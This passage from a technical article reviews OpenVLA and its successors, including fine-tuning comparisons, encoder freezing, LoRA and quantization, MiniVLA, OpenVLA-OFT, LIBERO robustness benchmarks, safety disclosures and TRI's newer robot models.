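The team next fine-tuned OpenVLA for the Franka, a robot arm used in research, with 10 to 150 demonstrations per task. They compared it with a fine-tuned Octo and with Diffusion Policy, which learns each task from scratch. (Benjamin Burchfiel of TRI co-wrote both the Diffusion Policy and OpenVLA papers.) They also fine-tuned Prismatic directly on the same demonstrations to see what OpenVLA's robot training had added.

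Three narrow tasks had a single instruction each: putting a carrot in a bowl, pouring corn into a pot and turning a pot upright. Three others required the robot to pick out the named object from several. On a second Franka set-up, the robot swept small objects into a dustpan. The table shows the pooled results for each group, in percent, including rollouts with changed objects or surroundings.

| Franka tasks | Rollouts | Diffusion Policy | Octo | Prismatic, fine-tuned directly | OpenVLA |
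|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single instruction | 45 | 81.1 | 20.0 | 43.3 | 68.9 |
| Several objects | 54 | 21.3 | 63.0 | 43.5 | 65.7 |
| Sweeping | 30 | 35.0 | 38.3 | 21.7 | 58.3 |

Diffusion Policy did better than OpenVLA on the narrow tasks. Under familiar conditions, it put the carrot in the bowl in 90% of rollouts and poured the corn in all of them, while OpenVLA succeeded in 70% and 50%. It also moved more smoothly. Diffusion Policy predicts several movements at once and receives the arm's joint state and the previous image, while OpenVLA receives one image and predicts one movement. Without these additional inputs and multi-step predictions, Diffusion Policy's average on the six tabletop tasks fell from 48.5% to 43.4%.

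Diffusion Policy was weak at following instructions when several objects were present. OpenVLA led it by 44 points on those tasks, but Octo, a model about 75 times smaller than OpenVLA, came within three points of OpenVLA's score. Octo did better at covering the named object with a towel, succeeding in 92% of rollouts against OpenVLA's 50%. OpenVLA's advantage was doing reasonably well on every type of task.

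In the abstract of their conference paper, Kim and colleagues report that OpenVLA beat Diffusion Policy by 20.4 points in "multi-task environments involving multiple objects". That figure seems to cover the Franka trials as a whole, where OpenVLA led by 18.7 points on the tabletop tasks and 23.3 on sweeping.

The comparison with Prismatic shows more about what caused the improvement, because the two models have the same design and fine-tuning data. OpenVLA's earlier robot training raised the tabletop average from 43.4% to 67.2% and the sweeping score from 21.7% to 58.3%.

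### Freezing the vision encoder

OpenVLA's developers got better results by training the vision encoder than by freezing it, whereas Prismatic had done best with a frozen encoder. In early tests, they trained two Prismatic models on BridgeData V2, both with the encoder frozen and with it unfrozen. Where they tested both versions, the unfrozen models succeeded in 80.0% of rollouts and the frozen ones in 46.7%. The gap was wider for the model with CLIP (18 successes out of 20 unfrozen, 5 frozen) than for the one with SigLIP (30 out of 40 unfrozen, 23 frozen). The team abandoned some trials of the frozen CLIP model because the arm behaved erratically and almost never succeeded.

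They repeated the comparison when fine-tuning for the Franka, with 33 rollouts per method on two tasks:

| What the team trained | Success (%) | Weights trained (millions) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 69.7 ± 7.2 | 7,188 | 163.3 |
| Everything except the vision encoder | 47.0 ± 6.9 | 6,760 | 156.2 |
| Vision encoder, token embeddings and last layer | 62.1 ± 7.9 | 914 | 64.0 |
| Last layer and token embeddings | 30.3 ± 6.1 | 465 | 51.4 |
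| LoRA | 68.2 ± 7.5 | 98 | 59.7 |

Freezing lowered the overall score, but the loss came from familiar objects, where full training scored 84% and the frozen version 45%. In the 11 rollouts with new objects, the frozen version was slightly ahead, with 5.5 successes to 4.5. The sample is very small, but this result would fit the usual argument for freezing, that it preserves general visual knowledge from earlier training.

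Kim and colleagues suggest that pretrained encoders may miss the fine spatial detail a robot needs for precise movements, but they did not test this. Their experiments measured success with and without freezing the encoders, but not what information the encoders' features contained. They also did not report results for a frozen version of the final fused encoder.

The reversal seems more likely to come from the training data and the task than from the learning rate alone, because OpenVLA used the same rate as Prismatic. Robot images look different from most web photographs, and predicting a movement depends directly on where things are.

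Later work supports part of the authors' explanation. *VLM4VLA* reports that training an encoder on control-related information improved results even when the encoder then stayed frozen during robot training. This suggests that ordinary pretrained features lack something useful for control, though that need not be fine spatial detail. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a much smaller controller around DINOv2, an encoder known for its spatial detail. Even so, freezing DINOv2 instead of adapting it to the task cut success from 97.0% to 77.2% on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

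*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) measured how closely a model's internal representations of images and instructions matched the robot's movements. Freezing the encoder reduced this match by 41% and success in simulation by 40%. The comparison involved only two models, so it cannot establish that the weaker match caused the drop in success.

*Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) reports that training an encoder directly on robot data damages its existing features, and proposes freezing only part of it. *MAPS*, which generally favours freezing the encoder, found that freezing certain parts helped on one benchmark but hurt on another. Partial freezing may be the better compromise, but the OpenVLA trials didn't include it.

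### Cheaper fine-tuning and inference

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the last method in the table above, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. For a weight matrix W, it uses

W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow, and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and B has 32 columns, B and A together have about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Kim and colleagues added such matrices throughout the network, including the vision encoder, and trained only 1.4% as many weights as full fine-tuning.

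LoRA scored 68.2%, close to the 69.7% for full fine-tuning. The standard error of the difference is about ten points, so a moderate loss could easily have gone undetected. The reduction in compute is clearer, since LoRA took 10 to 15 hours on one A100, compared with 5 to 15 hours on eight for full fine-tuning.

*OpenVLA: An Open-Source Vision-Language-Action Model* states that users can fine-tune the model on consumer graphics cards, but LoRA used almost 60 GB of memory in the paper's test, and an RTX 4090 has 24 GB. Smaller batches would need less memory, and the released script can also combine LoRA with quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits.

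Kim and colleagues also tested quantization for running the model. On the eight WidowX tasks, the usual 16-bit version scored 71.3% and used 16.8 GB of memory. The 4-bit version scored 71.9% with 7.0 GB, but the 8-bit version scored 58.1%. They suspected that the 8-bit version scored lower because it was slow, since extra conversion steps limited it to 1.2 movements a second on their graphics card. The 4-bit version ran at three a second, closer to the five a second in the training data.

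The OpenVLA researchers then tested whether the 8-bit model had done poorly because it was slow. They made the robot finish each movement before the model predicted the next one, so that speed no longer mattered. The 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions scored 70.0%, 74.4% and 68.8%, which are within the margin of error of each other. This indicated that the 8-bit model's predictions had been fine but had arrived too late.

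Kim and colleagues ran their main tests of LoRA, freezing and quantization on the earlier SigLIP-only model. They didn't repeat them on the final model, which would probably behave similarly but is slightly larger because of its second encoder.

### Releases and admitted limits

Besides the training code and data mixture, the team released two sets of weights, one for the final model and one for an early SigLIP-only model. They also released example fine-tuning scripts and a server program that lets a robot use a model running on another computer. The code has an MIT License. According to the OpenVLA repository, Meta's Llama license also applies to the weights, although the download page lists only the MIT License. Both models lost the ability to hold a conversation because the team trained them to output only movements.

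According to its model card, OpenVLA doesn't work on an unfamiliar type of robot or set-up without fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues write in the paper that the model takes a single image at a time, with no memory of earlier ones and no readings from the arm's joints. They add that it is far too slow for robots such as ALOHA, a two-armed system that needs 50 movements a second, and that its success rate was typically below 90%, even on the tasks they chose. Limited computing power kept them from testing whether a larger VLM would help, which visual features suit robots best, or whether OpenVLA should have kept learning from web data alongside the robot demonstrations.

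## Later use, independent tests and TRI's newer models

The OpenVLA release gave other researchers a working model they could modify. Some of their early work tried to fix two of the model's limits, slow output and the use of a single camera image.

### A smaller model

In *MiniVLA* (2024), a post for the Stanford AI Lab, Suneel Belkhale and Dorsa Sadigh replaced OpenVLA's language model with a half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They kept the fused vision encoder, so MiniVLA has about one billion parameters. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated robot-arm tasks, MiniVLA had a success rate of 82%, compared with 62% for OpenVLA.

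The smaller language model did not cause this rise, since on its own it scored 61.4%, level with OpenVLA. It was clearly worse at answering questions about images, and its score for reading text in images (TextVQA) fell from 42.7 to 33.8. But it was faster, making 12.5 movements a second instead of 5 on the same graphics card.

Most of the gain came from action chunks, which are several future movements predicted at once. With OpenVLA's method, eight movements would need 8 × 7 = 56 action tokens, generated one after another. Belkhale and Sadigh trained a separate small network to compress eight movements into a few code numbers, each standing for an entry in a learned list of movement patterns. The language model predicts the code numbers, and the small network turns them back into movements. This raised success to 77%, compared with 62.4% for the same compression applied to single movements.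 Adding either the previous camera image or a view from the robot's wrist raised success to about 82%.

Results were more mixed in SimplerEnv, which simulates tasks from physical robots. MiniVLA with action chunks placed a spoon correctly in 68% of attempts, compared with 44% for OpenVLA, but picked up an aubergine in only 14%, compared with OpenVLA's 66%.

### Faster output with OpenVLA-OFT

MiniVLA still generates its code numbers one at a time. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim and colleagues eliminated sequential generation and named the result OpenVLA-OFT, for "optimized fine-tuning".

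The original OpenVLA runs its language model seven times per movement, because each action token depends on the ones before it. OpenVLA-OFT adds empty placeholders to the input, one for every number it must output, and lets each placeholder use information from all the others. The model can then fill them all in a single run, so a chunk of eight movements takes one run instead of 56.

Kim and colleagues also dropped the 256 intervals. A small added network outputs each value directly, and the training loss becomes

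loss = average of |predicted value − demonstrated value|

With action tokens, the loss depends only on the probability given to the correct interval, so a small error can be penalized as much as a large one. The new loss penalizes small errors less than large ones. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study on a physical UR5 arm, describes the redesign as a move from a language-inspired formulation to a control-oriented one.

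The team tested the changes on four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each. The suites vary the layout (Spatial), the objects (Object), the goal (Goal) or the number of steps (Long), and each suite has 500 demonstrations.

| Version | Average success (%) | LIBERO-Long (%) | Movements per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned as before | 76.5 | 53.7 | 4.2 |
| All values at once, in chunks of eight | 90.2 | 86.5 | 108.8 |
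| Direct numerical output as well | 95.3 | 90.7 | 109.7 |
| Wrist camera and arm readings as well | 97.1 | 94.5 | 71.4 |

One run of the model takes 0.073 seconds and produces eight movements, and the robot carries out all eight before the model receives a new image. The 26-fold increase in speed therefore does not make the robot react 26 times faster. The success rates may be slightly too high, because the team tested several saved copies of the model from each training run and reported the best result.

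When Kim and colleagues applied the same recipe directly to Prismatic, without OpenVLA's robot training, average success on LIBERO fell by 5.2 points. In the earlier trials on a physical Franka arm, skipping that training had lowered success by about 24 points. The new recipe may make up for some of the missing robot data, or LIBERO's tasks may require less of it.

They then moved to ALOHA, the two-armed robot that had been too fast for the original model. Running it at 25 movements a second, they fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on 20 to 300 demonstrations per task for folding clothes, scooping food and putting items in a pot. The model tended to ignore the instruction, so they added a step that uses the instruction to rescale the image features inside the vision encoder:

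new features = (1 + γ) × features + β

Here the program computes γ and β from the instruction. Without this step, the robot reached for the named item a third of the time, no better than chance with three items. With it, OpenVLA-OFT had the highest average score of the five methods, leading the others by up to 15 points. It beat Physical Intelligence's π0, which had been trained on thousands of hours of two-armed data, while OpenVLA had been trained only on single-arm data. But each method made only 56 attempts and the scores include partial credit, so a narrow lead over the next-best method could be due to chance.

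A later comparison supports the direct numerical output. In *StarVLA-α*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026) built several controllers from Qwen3-VL, a newer VLM, and trained them on the same data, changing only the output stage. On simulated WidowX tasks, the OFT-style version succeeded in 64.6% of attempts and a version with compressed action tokens in 35.6%. The two were almost level on LIBERO, where scores are so high that there is little room to distinguish good controllers. Ye and colleagues report LIBERO averages of 98.8% for the OFT-style version and 97.8% for the other, although their scores for the four suites average 97.9% and 96.4%.

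### LIBERO with altered scenes

Standard LIBERO tests a model in scenes that closely resemble its training demonstrations, and several teams have altered the scenes to see how well models still perform. *OFlow* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 15.6% for OpenVLA on one such version, LIBERO-Plus, compared with 76.5% on the original.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 models on two tasks from each suite. The tests include 22 changes made before an attempt starts (S1 to S22) and 20 disturbances during it. The goal and the test for success stay the same, and the researchers checked every altered task by hand to make sure it was still possible. On average, the changes made in advance cut OpenVLA's success rate from 64.6% to 33.9% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 97.1% to 58.9%. The table gives the results for the LIBERO-Goal suite, in percent. The "receiver" is the place or container where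 the object has to go.

| Label | What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Position or angle of the target object | 1.7 | 33.3 |
| S2 | Position or angle of the receiver | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| S3 | Height of the receiver | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| S4 | Two objects swap places | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| S5 | An obstacle restricts the arm's path | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| S6 | Another object of the same kind replaces the target | 48.3 | 86.7 |
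| S7 | Shape of an opening, rim or receiving area | 35.0 | 58.3 |
| S8 | Size or proportions of the target | 33.3 | 83.3 |
| S9 | Fit between object and container | 43.3 | 81.7 |
| S10 | Irrelevant clutter | 46.7 | 91.7 |
| S11 | Similar-looking objects nearby | 41.7 | 85.0 |
| S12 | Something blocks the camera's view of the target | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| S13 | Colour or texture of objects | 31.7 | 90.0 |
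| S14 | Contrast or overall look of the scene | 16.7 | 93.3 |
| S15 | Position or angle of the camera | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| S16 | Field of view, resolution, cropping or lens distortion | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| S17 | Starting pose of the robot | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| S18 | Calibration of the robot | 51.7 | 81.7 |
| S19 | Noise, blur or compression in the image | 46.7 | 90.0 |
| S20 | Delays or changed control timing | 0.0 | 0.0 |
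| S21 | Wording of the instruction | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| S22 | Texture of the work surface | 43.3 | 88.3 |

OpenVLA-OFT handles changes in appearance well but mostly fails when the geometry changes, for instance when the receiver, the camera or the arm's starting pose is different. Some of the zeros are weak evidence about OpenVLA in particular, since 15 of the 17 models scored 5% or less on the timing change across all suites. The scores also come from only two tasks, so a result near 50% could mean that one task nearly always succeeded and the other nearly always failed.

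The extra wrist camera has a drawback that standard LIBERO doesn't show. Averaged over the four suites, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 15% of attempts when the main camera's position or angle changed, compared with 65% for a version without the wrist camera. The wrist camera did help when something blocked the main view, with success rates of 66% with it and 2% without it.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports odd behaviour in high-scoring models, observed before the benchmark was built. The robot still made its grasping movement after the object was removed, and it moved in nearly the same way when meaningless text replaced the instruction. The paper cautions that such examples do not prove memorisation. But the examples make the 88.3% for reworded instructions hard to interpret, because a model that mostly ignores the wording would also do well on that test.

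In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that changes to the instruction text can nevertheless make OpenVLA-OFT fail almost every time. They ran all 40 LIBERO tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths, and average success fell from 92.5% to 48.6%. Adding distracting clauses to the original instruction, even just one, cut the model to 0.4% of its normal success, or about 2 successes in 600 attempts. AVA-VLA collapsed in the same way, while the other five models kept 60% or more of their normal success. Typing errors, vague instructions and rewordings left OpenVLA-OFT with about 65% of its normal success.

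The instruction therefore influences OpenVLA-OFT's movements, but not in the way a user would want. The cause could be the unfamiliar length or format of the text, which Chen and colleagues did not test separately. Kim and colleagues left the instruction-based rescaling out of their LIBERO models, so whether it would help here is also unknown.

The average losses in LIBERO-MOR need more cautious interpretation than the collapse. One model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% of its normal success whether the motion blur was mild, medium or strong. Because its loss did not grow with the blur, part of that loss may come from something else in the test set-up.

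### What simulation can show about physical robots

A simulator lets researchers change one thing at a time and repeat the test thousands of times. LIBERO-MOR used 13,400 attempts per model, while OpenVLA's original comparison on two physical robots used 230. If a model fails in simulation because the camera has moved a few centimetres, that is good evidence that it relies too heavily on the camera's exact position.

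Success in simulation is weaker evidence than success in physical trials that a real robot will work. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not vary mass, friction or stiffness, and it represents a lost grasp by setting the outcome directly instead of simulating the forces. Chen and colleagues vary mass and friction, but they list experiments on physical robots as future work for LIBERO-MOR. The ALOHA trials are small, but they remain the better evidence that OpenVLA-OFT works outside a simulator.

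### Safety

The stress tests give some reason for concern about the safety of people near a robot arm. When the target moved during the arm's approach, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of attempts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested pausing the robot after a disturbance as a precaution. This raised average success by 19 to 28 percentage points for four of the five models tested, but lowered OpenVLA-OFT's from 64.6% to 48.9%. With the pause, its score stayed between 46% and 56% whatever the disturbance, so the pause itself seems to have caused most of the failures. The fault could lie in the model or in how the test program resumed it.

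OpenVLA cannot decline an instruction in words or indicate when it is uncertain. It does assign probabilities to its action tokens, which a monitoring program could use to estimate uncertainty. OpenVLA-OFT is faster and more accurate, but it outputs numerical actions without probabilities, so it lacks this possible warning signal.

OpenVLA's 2024 entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, lists "None" for safety policies, guardrails, usage restrictions, safety evaluations by the developers and red-teaming (attempts to make a system misbehave) by outsiders. According to the entry, the model also has no shutdown procedure, but it is a base model, which others adapt before use. These findings describe what the developers disclosed and are not test results. They would be more worrying for a commercial product than for a research release, but they mean that anyone who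 installs OpenVLA on a robot has to supply the speed limits, force limits and emergency stop.

### TRI's newer models

TRI's own work has moved away from OpenVLA's design. Mercat, Keh and colleagues (2026) released *VLA Foundry*, a single codebase for language, image and robot training. Laboratories can use it to change the language model's text data and measure the effect on the robot, which was not possible with OpenVLA's ready-made language model.

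To demonstrate this, the team built one model from scratch. They trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters on public text, added a new vision encoder and trained both on captioned images. They took the language model from 80% of the way through its text training, the point that had worked best in the earlier study by Keh and colleagues. They built a second model from Qwen3-VL and trained both models on about 47,000 demonstrations on physical robots and 7,500 in simulation.

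Neither model uses Prismatic's fused encoder or OpenVLA's action tokens. A separate network of over 300 million parameters produces a chunk of movements by gradually refining it, much as Octo does.

The team compared them with LBM, TRI's earlier and smaller robot model, on LBM Eval, a simulator of two-armed tabletop tasks. Each model made 200 attempts at each of 16 tasks that had appeared in training.

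| Model | Parameters (billions) | Robot data | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBM | 0.6 | Physical, simulated and public collections | Baseline |
| From scratch, simulation only | 1.7 | Simulated | Level with LBM |
| From scratch, all data | 1.7 | Physical and simulated | Lowest of the four |
| Built on Qwen3-VL | 2.1 | Physical and simulated | 23 points above LBM |

Only the last two models use the same robot data. Qwen3-VL's better result fits the team's view that a stronger VLM makes a stronger robot controller, but it is also larger and has a much bigger vision encoder. The language model trained from scratch was weak, scoring 26.6% on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%.

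The starting model also affected whether training on many tasks helped. The Qwen3-VL version did better when trained on all tasks than on a single task, and better still when the team then fine-tuned it on that task. The from-scratch model did worse after training on many tasks, even with fine-tuning afterward, than after training on each task alone.

VLA Foundry also shows that results in such tests depend on the simulator. A model trained only on data from physical robots scored almost 0% in simulation, and some models did worse on the public version of LBM Eval than on TRI's internal version of the same tasks. Mercat and colleagues report no results on physical robots and say they do not address safety or failure detection.

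Russ Tedrake, one of OpenVLA's TRI co-authors, now runs Walden Robotics, a Toyota spin-out that builds factory robots with a humanoid upper body on wheels. Popa (2026) reports in *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and no legs* that the company had raised $300 million at a $1.1 billion valuation by July 2026, with Toyota among the lead investors, and that its robots already work in a Toyota factory.

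### General-purpose models as robot controllers

General-purpose models have begun to produce robot demonstrations too. The training set that accompanies *LIBERO-Pro2.0* contains 39,390 simulated demonstrations collected from people, the robot model π0.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model used with the coding tool Codex. This weakens the argument that a robot always needs a model trained specifically on robot data, although all 17 models scored on the benchmark were robot models. Speed and the ability to run locally remain arguments for specialised models. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, can produce 78 movements a second for two arms on a single A100 chip. General-purpose models may also make specialised ones cheaper to train by supplying demonstrations that people would otherwise have to record.
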